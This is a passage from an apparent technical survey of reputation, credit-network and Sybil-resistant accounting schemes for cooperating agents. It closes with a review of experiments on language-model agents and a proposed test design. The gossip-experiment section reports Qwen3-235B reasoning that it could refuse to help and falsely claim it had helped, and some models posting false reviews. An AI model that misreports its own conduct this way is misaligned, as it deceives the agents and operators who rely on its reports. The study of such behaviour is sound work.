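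1. Each sends the other a list of up to 2,000 possible intermediaries, starting with those it has come across most often.
2. They find the names on both lists, and the laboratory picks up to ten at random.
3. The software firm supplies a receipt from each of these, signed and dated by the intermediary, showing how much the firm has given and taken.
4. The laboratory calculates the firm's reputation and decides whether to help.
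5. If it helps, the software firm signs for what it receives. The laboratory reports this to the intermediaries, which transfer that much of the firm's credit to the laboratory.

For each intermediary, the laboratory divides the help it has received from the intermediary, or on the intermediary's recommendation, by the help it has given to the intermediary or on its recommendation. Suppose this ratio is 6/4, or 1.5, for the law firm, and the law firm's receipt gives a ratio of the same kind for the software firm of 8/10, or 0.8. The product is 1.2. If the same calculation for the charity gives 0.8, the average of the two results is 1.0, which is above the default threshold of 0.9, so the laboratory helps the software firm. If the laboratory and the software firm had dealt with each other before, the laboratory would have used only their own history.

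Popular users need too little help for everyone else to earn enough credit by serving them. In the BitTorrent data, the 2,000 most popular users accounted for only 1.6 per cent of demand. The protocol therefore gives 100 times as much credit for directly helping an intermediary. This also rewards intermediaries for answering queries, because others are keen to serve them. But it gives intermediaries considerable power, and a popular agent could sell false receipts. Piatek and colleagues reply that such an agent would first have to help many others, and would lose its influence if it stopped helping.

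Limiting the intermediaries to ten hardly reduced coverage. In 96 per cent of randomly chosen pairs, at least one of the ten was among the 2,000 most popular users. The researchers estimated that updates would take up about 3 megabytes a day for each popular intermediary. A user that helped a stranger would meet most of the same intermediaries again within a few hundred interactions, whereas direct repayment might take tens of thousands.

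The researchers then compared their program with ordinary BitTorrent on PlanetLab, a research network, where 100 computers downloaded a 25-megabyte file. The median download time fell by 21 per cent, from 972 to 766 seconds, and about three quarters of the computers finished sooner. However, the one-hop group had already shared another file, so its members could identify the fast computers. The improvement came from sending data to those computers first. The test therefore provides little evidence on whether one-hop reputations make selfish users contribute more.

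### Credit networks

In a credit network, an agent that vouches for another has to cover the debt if the other defaults. Suppose the software firm wants a legal search worth 3 hours of computing time, but the law firm doesn't know the software firm. The law firm lets the laboratory owe it up to 6 hours, and the laboratory lets the software firm owe it up to 4. The law firm can then run the search for a stranger using two bilateral ledgers, one showing that the laboratory owes the law firm 3 hours and the other that the software firm owes the laboratory 3.

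If the software firm disappears, the laboratory loses 3 hours and still owes the law firm. It can't lose more than the 4 hours of credit it chose to extend. Fake identities don't help the software firm, because the laboratory has no reason to give them credit and anything they obtain through the firm counts towards the same limit. Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, give this as the reason credit networks resist fake identities. An agent that vouches for its own fake identity is liable for whatever that identity takes.

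Credit networks also suit the ring of one-way needs. If the law firm later borrows 3 hours of computing time from the software firm, each of the three agents owes 3 hours to one of the others and is owed 3 hours by the other. They can cancel all three debts at once, although none has repaid another directly.

The laboratory needs a reason to take on this risk, so it might charge a fee. A credit line also reaches its limit if help keeps flowing in one direction. Finding a chain with enough credit on every link becomes harder as the network grows, as Lian and colleagues point out about Scrivener, a file-sharing scheme that trades along chains. Above all, someone must already trust each agent enough to extend it credit. Companies with existing contracts may do so, but an unknown agent in an open market will often find nobody willing.

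### How much trust a scheme can pass on

Seuken and Parkes studied what is possible without such existing trust. In their model, agents exchange work of equal quality, measured in the same unit. Only the agents involved can observe an exchange, and they report it voluntarily. A scheme uses these reports to score agents from each helper's point of view, and the helper gives its next unit of work to the requester with the highest score. Agents can create new identities with almost no effort. The results depend on the following definitions, where i is the helper and j is an agent that vouches for others.

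| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Independence of disconnected agents | Adding or removing an agent that has exchanged no work leaves all other scores unchanged |
| Anonymity | Renaming the other agents does not change the scores that i gives them |
| Long-term misreport-proofness | A false report never raises the reporter's score or lowers a rival's, even after later exchanges |
| Strong transitive trust | In any network, some j can do enough work for i that i will then help any number of newcomers, one after another, if each has done a set amount of work for j and j truthfully reports it |
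| Weak transitive trust | The same, but i need help only one such newcomer |
| Strongly beneficial attack | As the attacker repeats the attack, the work it takes divided by the work it does grows without limit |
| Weakly beneficial attack | The attacker obtains a unit of work it would not otherwise have received, or a fake identity obtains one without lowering the attacker's score |

Seuken and Parkes proved three theorems about schemes with the first three properties. Any such scheme that also has strong transitive trust is open to strongly beneficial attacks. At least one such scheme with weak transitive trust resists all strongly beneficial attacks. But every such scheme with even weak transitive trust is open to weakly beneficial attacks.

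The proof of the first theorem relies on i being unable to tell a real newcomer from a fake one. Suppose j does 10 units of work for i, which is enough for i to help every newcomer that has worked for j. Now j creates 1,000 identities and reports that each has worked for it. Creating them changes no scores, because they are disconnected. By anonymity, i must treat them exactly as it would treat 1,000 real newcomers, so it gives each of them a unit. Misreport-proofness means that vouching for them cannot lower j's score. Through these identities, j has received 1,000 units of work for 10, and it can make the ratio as large as it likes by adding more. The third theorem follows from the same argument with a single fake newcomer.

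The researchers illustrate their results with three versions of a scheme called Drop-Edge. The basic version calculates maximum flows but ignores any report from an agent that is asking for work. The next table applies the rules of all three versions to an attacker that does 10 units of work for the laboratory and creates 1,000 fake identities. For simplicity, the laboratory helps anyone with a positive score.

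| Scheme | What happens when someone j vouched for takes a unit | Most the attacker can take | Does honest vouching reduce j's own credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-Edge | j can go on vouching as before | about 10,000 | no |
| Variant 1 | j's power to vouch falls by one unit | 20 | no |
| Variant 2 | j's own credit falls by one unit | 10 | yes |

In Variant 1, fake identities that take 10 units use up j's power to vouch, but j can still claim 10 for itself. Variant 2 prevents this by deducting what the agents j recommends receive from j's own credit. However, j then does better by keeping quiet about honest newcomers that have helped it, so the scheme is no longer misreport-proof. The one-hop protocol and credit networks also make an agent use up its own credit or borrowing limit when it passes trust on. A designer must therefore either tolerate limited cheating or find another way to reward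 agents for vouching.

### The reply from Delft

An earlier theorem, in Seuken and Parkes's *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms* (2011), went further. It assumed only that a single good report from a known partner can raise an unknown agent's score, a property they called single-report responsiveness. Together with misreport-proofness, anonymity (then called symmetry) and independence of disconnected agents, this property was supposed to make a strongly beneficial attack unavoidable. Almost any useful way of sharing records has this property, so the theorem seemed to rule out nearly all of them.

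In the 2020 TU Delft thesis *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms in P2P Networks*, Stannat found a gap in the 2011 proof, which treated the attack as free because creating the fake identity and reporting on it involve no work. But i listens to j only because j has worked for i. If that work counts as part of the attack, the attacker has done some work, and a single fake identity may take only a limited amount in return. The attack is then weakly beneficial at best. Stannat and colleagues confirmed in 2021 that the 2011 result fails under these stricter definitions.

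This objection does not affect the 2014 theorems, because they already count the work that j does first. Stannat's own results also support the main lesson. He proved that strongly beneficial attacks become possible again, at least as measured by scores, if the total score of fake identities can grow without limit, either across those that one agent vouches for or along a chain of them that vouch for one another.

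Stannat then gave conditions that are enough to prevent such attacks. Among other things, the fake identities that one agent vouches for must not score more in total than a single one would, totals along a chain must stay finite, and an agent's score must not exceed that of the weakest link connecting it to the helper.

Even these conditions limit only scores, and an agent with a finite score can receive unlimited help if its score doesn't fall as it takes help. Stannat shows this with personalised hitting time, which starts at the helper, follows random links to agents that have given help, and scores each agent by its chance of being reached. In his example, a fake identity scores 0.27 and an honest agent 0.10. After the fake takes a unit of help, it still scores 0.27 and the honest agent scores 0.12, so the fake can keep being chosen over the honest agent indefinitely. His remedy multiplies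 every score by the total help the helper has received minus the total it has given. The helper stops helping anyone once the two totals are equal, which limits its losses but could also make it refuse honest agents.

### Choosing how far to share

An operator can use a log of past requests to compare depths. For each request, it checks whether the requester had already helped the helper, had helped an agent that had helped the helper, and so on. In the eight-request log used earlier, a second step adds requests 3 and 4 to the two that direct credit covers, which raises coverage from 25 to 50 per cent. A third step adds nothing, because three of the remaining requests came from agents that had helped nobody, and in the other, the law firm had not yet received any help, so no chain could lead to it.

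The operator then compares coverage with c/b, as before. At Maze's 60 per cent coverage, help need only be worth 1.7 times what it takes to give, compared with 33 times at 3 per cent. The operator can choose the smallest depth at which coverage exceeds c/b by some margin, since each extra step exposes helpers to more false reports. Before adding a step, it should try keeping one record per owner instead of one per agent, which may raise coverage enough.

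*MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) reduces trust gradually with distance instead of cutting it off after a set number of steps. It follows random chains of past help and stops at each step with a fixed probability. If that probability is 40 per cent, 36 per cent of chains last at least two steps and 8 per cent at least five. It also lowers the scores of agents that the helper can reach only through one particular intermediary, because fake identities often depend on a single link to the honest part of the network.

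Both reductions limited what attackers gained in simulated attacks on three years of records from the online forum of MakerDAO, a blockchain organisation. The penalty for depending on one intermediary distorted the other scores less, so it may be the better one to strengthen first. But it also falls on honest newcomers, who often know only one established agent.

Giving less weight to old records, by contrast, increased the attackers' gains, because they could add new identities every week and the scheme gave new reports more weight. Discounting old records does protect helpers against traitors, so an operator may want to do it when judging an agent's own conduct, while limiting how much influence recent arrivals have as reviewers.

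Whatever the depth, the operator should limit the total help that others can get through one agent's recommendations, and reduce that limit each time someone uses one. If the law firm has given the laboratory 5 hours of help, then 5 hours is a reasonable limit on the total for all the agents the firm recommends. Without a limit, a second step is enough to let in any number of fake identities. To encourage honest agents to keep recommending others, the operator could restore part of the limit whenever a recommended agent later gives help.

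Agents should share ratings of skill across fewer steps than records of help given and taken, because each step adds another judge who may not know the field. Sharing across two steps also reduces privacy, because the law firm must tell its partners who has helped it, and clients may object. The firm can report only its largest suppliers, as BarterCast does, but this leaves some help unreported.

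Finally, the operator should consider which agents deal with each other. If a few long-lived agents deal with most of the others, one-hop reputations can cover much of the network with little computation, as long as helpers use several intermediaries and can replace any that misbehave. If agents form clusters that rarely trade with one another, two steps will cover requests within a cluster but few between clusters. A credit line between two well-known members of different clusters can then allow agents in one cluster to help agents in the other, and those two members can decide in advance how much they are prepared to lose.

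## Testing the schemes on language-model agents

A log can show how many requesters each scheme would recognise, but not what a language model will do with the record. The model may ignore it, punish too harshly or help everyone regardless. Researchers have begun to test how models respond, mostly with simple games in which agents earn points.

### CoopEval

The CoopEval benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues compares several ways of sustaining cooperation, using the same six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. It prompts each model to maximise its own points and gives actions neutral names so that the model cannot simply recognise a famous game.

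The models played four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each decide at the same time whether to give up 1 point so that the other gains 2. In the public goods game, three agents each decide whether to put a point into a pool, then split 1.5 times the total equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but the seller who named it gets 2 points more and the other gets 2 fewer. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money while a partner decides whether to share the returns. Like the donation game, all four give self-interested agents a reason not to cooperate if they play only once.

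Agents with no mechanism played once. Agents with a fixed partner played repeatedly and saw the last three rounds. Agents with changing partners met a random partner each round and saw what that partner had done in its last three rounds. A fuller version of this record also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved towards others. Each round had a 0.8 probability of being followed by another. To reduce the effect of chance, the researchers always ran 15 rounds instead of ending games at random, and gave later rounds correspondingly less weight.

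They also tested mediation and contracts. A mediator is a program that chooses moves for agents that delegate to it. A good one cooperates if everyone has delegated and refuses otherwise, so nobody gains by staying out. A contract attaches payments to actions. If an agent that refuses in the prisoner's dilemma must pay the other 2 points, helping earns 2 and refusing earns 1, whatever the other agent does. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

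The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means that everyone refuses and 1 means that everyone cooperates.

| | No mechanism | Fixed partner | Changing partners, simple record | Changing partners, fuller record | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
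| Traveller's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Average after selection | 0.02 | 0.99 | – | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the last row, the researchers simulated owners switching to whichever models earn more. They started with equal shares of the six models and adjusted the shares over 1,000 steps according to each model's payoff against the current mix. With fixed partners, the average rose from 0.59 to 0.99 as the shares of the weakest performers shrank, though the models did not change. Without a mechanism, the same process removed the little cooperation there was.

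No such figure exists for reputation because the simulation requires each model's payoff against each of the others. When partners change every round, a model's payoff depends on the whole population and on what its partners have done elsewhere, so it can't be assigned to a pair. Selection might therefore raise or lower cooperation under reputation. Results with fixed partners are a poor guide to which, since Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned the most of the six models with fixed partners but the least with either kind of record.

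Contracts did better than mediation at first, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a good mediator. After selection, the two were equally effective. Both benefit from a game that accurately tracks who cooperated and enforces the agreement, an advantage that agents exchanging favours will often lack.

### How the models used the records

Tewolde and colleagues prove that, in theory, all of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation under the settings they chose. The low scores under reputation therefore come from how the models played. The models refused to cooperate 80 to 100 per cent of the time when their partner had refused in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

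In the first round with changing partners, the models other than Gemini refused to cooperate 50 to 100 per cent of the time in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. Those refusals went on their records and gave later partners a reason to refuse them. Under reputation, uncertainty about other agents' intentions appeared in the models' written reasoning for 58 per cent of decisions, far more than under the other mechanisms.

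The simple record beat the fuller one in all four games, which is weak evidence that extra history confused the models. When the researchers reran the prisoner's dilemma with different lengths of history and different chances of another round, the fuller record did better in two of the five settings.

In those extra runs, average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma with the simple record also fell from 1.54 to 1.32 points as the probability of another round rose from 0.7 to 0.9. This contradicts theory, which says a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. The models may handle long histories poorly, as Tewolde and colleagues suggest for the length of the record, but that does not explain why a longer future lowered payoffs.

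### The comparison that is missing

In CoopEval, the condition that scored 0.59 kept partners the same and showed agents their shared past, while the condition that scored 0.32 changed partners and showed agents one another's records. The lower score may be due entirely to the change of partners, so the results don't establish that bilateral ledgers work better than global reputation. A fair comparison needs a third condition, which CoopEval lacks, where partners change and each agent remembers only its own exchanges.

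The earlier formula for ledgers suggests how the third condition might have turned out. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, b is 2, c is 1 and the probability of another round is 0.8, so ledgers could sustain help among at most five agents. The sample prompt for reputation includes an agent numbered 10, which suggests that the groups were larger. In theory, ledgers would have failed in groups that large, but a shared record could have worked. Language models don't always follow the theory, so this prediction would need to be tested.

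The reputation condition also mixed direct and indirect reciprocity, since partners could meet again. In the sample prompt, an agent faces the same partner two rounds in a row. The test was easier than a real market in other respects, because every record was accurate, no agent filed reports, and no agent returned under a new name. Agents had to interpret raw histories and did not receive a score or a label, so CoopEval did not test anything like EigenTrust or a social norm with fixed rules.

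### Gossip between agents that never meet again

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents did much better with shared information. Nine agents played the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1 for 36 rounds. Each agent had four opportunities to help and four to receive help, and no pair met more than once. After each decision, the receiver posted a public message about the helper in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Before deciding whether to help, an agent could read all earlier messages and its own history. The prompt described the agents as self-interested and far-sighted, and the rounds as continuing indefinitely.

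The researchers ran the same game without messages. They also ran it with a signal of 0 or 1 in place of the messages, and told the agents in only some of these runs that 1 meant approval. The table gives the percentage of opportunities in which agents helped.

| Model | No gossip | Written gossip | 0 or 1, meaning agreed | 0 or 1, meaning not agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 0 | 94 | 100 | 87 |
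| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 47 | 26 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 81 | 10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 | 56 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 36 | 19 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 99 | 20 |
| Average | 6 | 86 | 77 | 43 |

Shared information may have worked so much better here than in CoopEval partly because its meaning was clearer. The signals were the same in the last two columns, but agents helped almost twice as often when they knew what a signal meant. CoopEval's agents had to work out for themselves what a past refusal implied. The gossip messages contained a judgement, such as a warning that an agent had refused repeatedly, which made it easier for agents to respond in the same way.

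The games also differed. In Zhu and colleagues' game, help was worth five times what the helper gave up, compared with twice in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma. Each run used a single model, so agents met others that reasoned as they did, whereas CoopEval mixed strong and weak models. Zhu and colleagues also tried a version in which both agents decide at the same time, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In that version, average cooperation with gossip was 65 per cent, and Llama 4 Maverick cooperated only 17 per cent of the time. Comparing the two studies therefore can't establish how much of the difference in their results was due to gossip alone.

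The comparison with no gossip does not test ledgers either. Agents kept private histories, but these were useless because no partner ever returned. Theory predicts a score of zero for self-interested agents in that situation.

The models that reason before answering responded closely to incentives. When the prompt said that the game would end after a fixed number of rounds, they almost never helped, even with gossip. They also helped more when the prompt gave more weight to future points. o4-mini helped 1 per cent of the time when a point in the next round counted for a tenth of a point now, and 97 per cent of the time when it counted for half. The theoretical threshold for sustaining help is a weight of c/b, here a fifth. GPT-4o mini helped at least 96 per cent of the time in all of these cases, which makes it easy to exploit.

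Gossip also worked in a simulated market where six sellers chose the quality of their products and six buyers posted reviews. The share of high-quality products rose from 11 to 99 per cent with the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1, but only from 0 to 13 per cent with GPT-4o mini.

### Exploitative partners and false reports

Zhu and colleagues tested how agents respond to exploitation by adding one that always refused to help and never posted messages. The others helped it less as they encountered it more often and as reports of its refusals spread. In another test, two colluders always refused to help, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders, partly because they compared the messages with their own experience.

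Helpers' false reports about themselves did more damage. When helpers could also post their own accounts of what they had done, average cooperation across the eight models fell from 86 to 58 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning version and o4-mini were hardly affected, but Llama 4 Maverick dropped from 94 to 15 per cent, Kimi-K2 from 73 to 22 and Qwen3-235B from 69 to zero. In one example, Qwen3-235B reasoned that it could refuse to help in the first round and claim to have helped, since nobody had a track record yet. Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip still promotes cooperation with most models, but the three large drops matter to a designer who can't choose which models join.

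Some agents made false reports for no obvious reason. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite thanked an agent for helping, though that agent had refused, and Qwen3-235B condemned an agent that had helped for refusing. A registry that lets language models write reviews therefore needs to check each review against what happened, even if every reviewer is honest.

### Language models as judges of reputation

A scheme may also use a language model to assign good and bad labels. Pires and colleagues gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help another person, together with the recipient's reputation. The models had to label the person who helped or refused as good or bad. All except Llama 2 7B generally labeled people good for helping a good recipient and bad for refusing to help one.

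Most models gave a good label to any agent that helped a bad recipient, which is lenient towards agents that support free-riders. The models disagreed about whether refusing to help a bad recipient was justified. In most model families, newer and larger versions accepted such refusals more often, moving from image scoring towards simple standing. That change should improve cooperation when labels are public. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, the norm that works best with public labels.

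Whether language models forgive too readily depends on the model and its task. Tewolde and colleagues cite Fontana and colleagues (2025), who found that earlier models were more forgiving than people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the gossip experiments, models without reasoning mostly responded to a refusal with a neutral comment, while reasoning models mostly criticised it. But the models in CoopEval refused nearly every partner that had just refused someone else. The same agent might therefore be too lenient when reviewing how others behaved and too harsh when deciding whom to help.

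Judging groups is even harder. Wei and colleagues found that cooperation in groups depends on a simple rule of helping if all the others are good and withholding help if any is bad. Language models became more punitive when they received more social information, but they didn't fully follow the rule.

Small errors by a judge can have large effects. GPT-4o judged agents much as simple standing would, but its judgements led to little cooperation in the simulations because it sometimes excused agents that had refused to help good ones. Nearly all models' verdicts also varied with the gender and cultural background suggested by people's names, and even more with the subject of the request.

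Prompts can change the norm a judge applies, but not always for the better. When Pires and colleagues told models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, all the models they tried moved towards image scoring. With public labels, that norm sustains less cooperation than simple standing, so in a system with a shared database, asking the judge to promote cooperation could reduce it.

It is safer to let an ordinary program assign the labels. A norm such as simple standing has only four cases, so a program can apply it without error. The language model then only has to decide whether the help was adequate, and the operator can remove both parties' names first.

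### Experiments with people

Experiments on people are a useful comparison but don't fill the gap either. Tewolde and colleagues contrast their results with those of Dufwenberg and colleagues (2001), who found that people tended to give more under indirect than direct reciprocity. That experiment studied a different kind of indirect reciprocity, in which people who have received help pass it on to someone else. It didn't test whether a good record attracts help, so it doesn't contradict CoopEval.

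An experiment by the economists Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) is closer to the choice between ledgers and reputation. They compared a market of strangers with two others, one where buyers could see feedback on sellers and one where the same pairs traded repeatedly. Feedback improved trade substantially, but fixed pairs improved it more. The economists attribute the gap to a public goods problem. When a buyer takes a risk on a seller, the resulting information benefits every later buyer, whereas in a fixed partnership the benefit stays with the pair.

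As in CoopEval, fixed partners ranked first, shared records second and strangers last. The experiment also has the same limitation as CoopEval, because it did not compare private and shared records among people whose partners change but sometimes return.

People seem to prefer simple records too. Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment by Milinski and colleagues (2001) in which people mostly judged others by whether they had helped, without considering whom they had refused.

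### A test that designers can run

All the language models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released more capable ones. If newer models follow incentives as closely as the reasoning models did in the gossip experiments, they will help when helping benefits them and exploit a scheme when it does not. This is a guess. Results for one model can be badly wrong for another, so a designer should test the models that will use the scheme.

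The test should include the condition missing from the published experiments. It should keep the agents, requests and turnover the same and vary only what a helper can see about the requester.

| Scheme | What the helper sees |
|---|---|
| No record | The request alone, with no name |
| Bilateral ledger | Help this requester has given the helper and taken from it |
| Global score | One score based on the requester's conduct towards everyone |
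| One-step sharing | The bilateral ledger, plus help the requester has given to agents that have helped the helper, limited to the amount each of those agents gave |

An ordinary program should keep the records and calculate the scores. Each decision should start with an empty conversation, because an agent that remembers earlier rounds has a private ledger even when it is supposed to have no record. The prompts should be equally long and should explain what each number means, because such explanations made a large difference in the gossip experiments. They should not reveal when the test will end.

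Twenty agents and 60 rounds are enough for a first test. In each round, every agent asks one randomly chosen other agent for help, with b = 7 and c = 1. The designer should run the test once with 5 per cent of agents leaving each round and once with 20 per cent, and tell the agents which rate applies. By the earlier formulas, ledgers should sustain help among up to 56 agents at the lower rate but only 11 at the higher one, so with 20 agents they should work only at the lower rate. A global score should work at both rates if helpers can see a record for about 18 per cent of requesters. The test shows whether the models behave as the formulas predict.

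Each scheme then faces three populations:

- **Ordinary agents only.** All 20 run on the models that the designer expects to use.
- **Free-riders.** Simple programs that always ask and never help replace four of the agents.
- **Renamed free-riders.** The same four programs take a new name after every favour they receive.

If the real scheme will accept reports that nobody checks, a fourth population should contain free-riders that falsely report receiving help from one another. Otherwise, the test will overstate how well the global score works.

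The designer should test every scheme on the same five random schedules of requests and departures. With four schemes, three populations and two rates of turnover, this makes 120 runs and up to 144,000 decisions, nearly three times as many as in CoopEval. A designer with a smaller budget can begin with one rate of turnover. Decisions within a run influence one another, so the designer should compare the schemes' results on each schedule rather than treat every decision as independent evidence.

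The first 20 rounds only build up records. From round 21, the designer should measure the following.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from helping | Ordinary agents' average payoff per round, divided by b − c | Little better than with no record |
| Reward for free-riding | Free-riders' average payoff minus ordinary agents' | Above zero |
| Undeserved refusals | Share of ordinary agents' requests that other ordinary agents refuse | Rises as the run continues |
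| Treatment of newcomers | Rounds until an ordinary newcomer receives help as often as established agents | Longer than most agents stay |
| Effect of renaming | Favours per free-rider with new names, minus favours without | Well above zero |
| Coverage | Share of requests for which the helper sees any record | Below the level the theory requires |
| Overhead | Model usage and delay per favour caused by the record | Close to b − c |

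The average payoff can be misleading on its own. Suppose most requests succeed under a scheme, but ordinary agents earn 4.2 points per round and free-riders earn 4.9. Every owner then has a reason to switch their agent to free-riding, so the scheme is unlikely to last.

The designer can repeat the test with 2, 10 and 18 free-riders to see where such switching would lead. If ordinary agents earn more in all three cases, helping should spread from almost any starting point. If they earn more only when free-riders are rare, the market needs a cooperative majority from the start. These tests also provide the evidence on selection that CoopEval could not produce for reputation, because they compare payoffs within whole populations and don't need a payoff for each pair.

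The designer can compare two models the same way, by mixing them in different proportions and checking which earns more under each scheme. A model that does well only because others are generous will lose its advantage as its share grows.

Finally, the designer should test the most promising schemes again on real tasks. Each agent gets a fixed budget for model usage and a list of its own jobs, and any help it gives comes out of that budget. Suitable tasks, such as repairing a program so that it passes hidden tests, have answers that the designer can check but the agents can't see. The designer can then measure b directly as the jobs the receiver gains, and c as the jobs the helper loses. Real tasks also expose a form of free-riding that the points game leaves out, in which an agent accepts every request but does the work badly.
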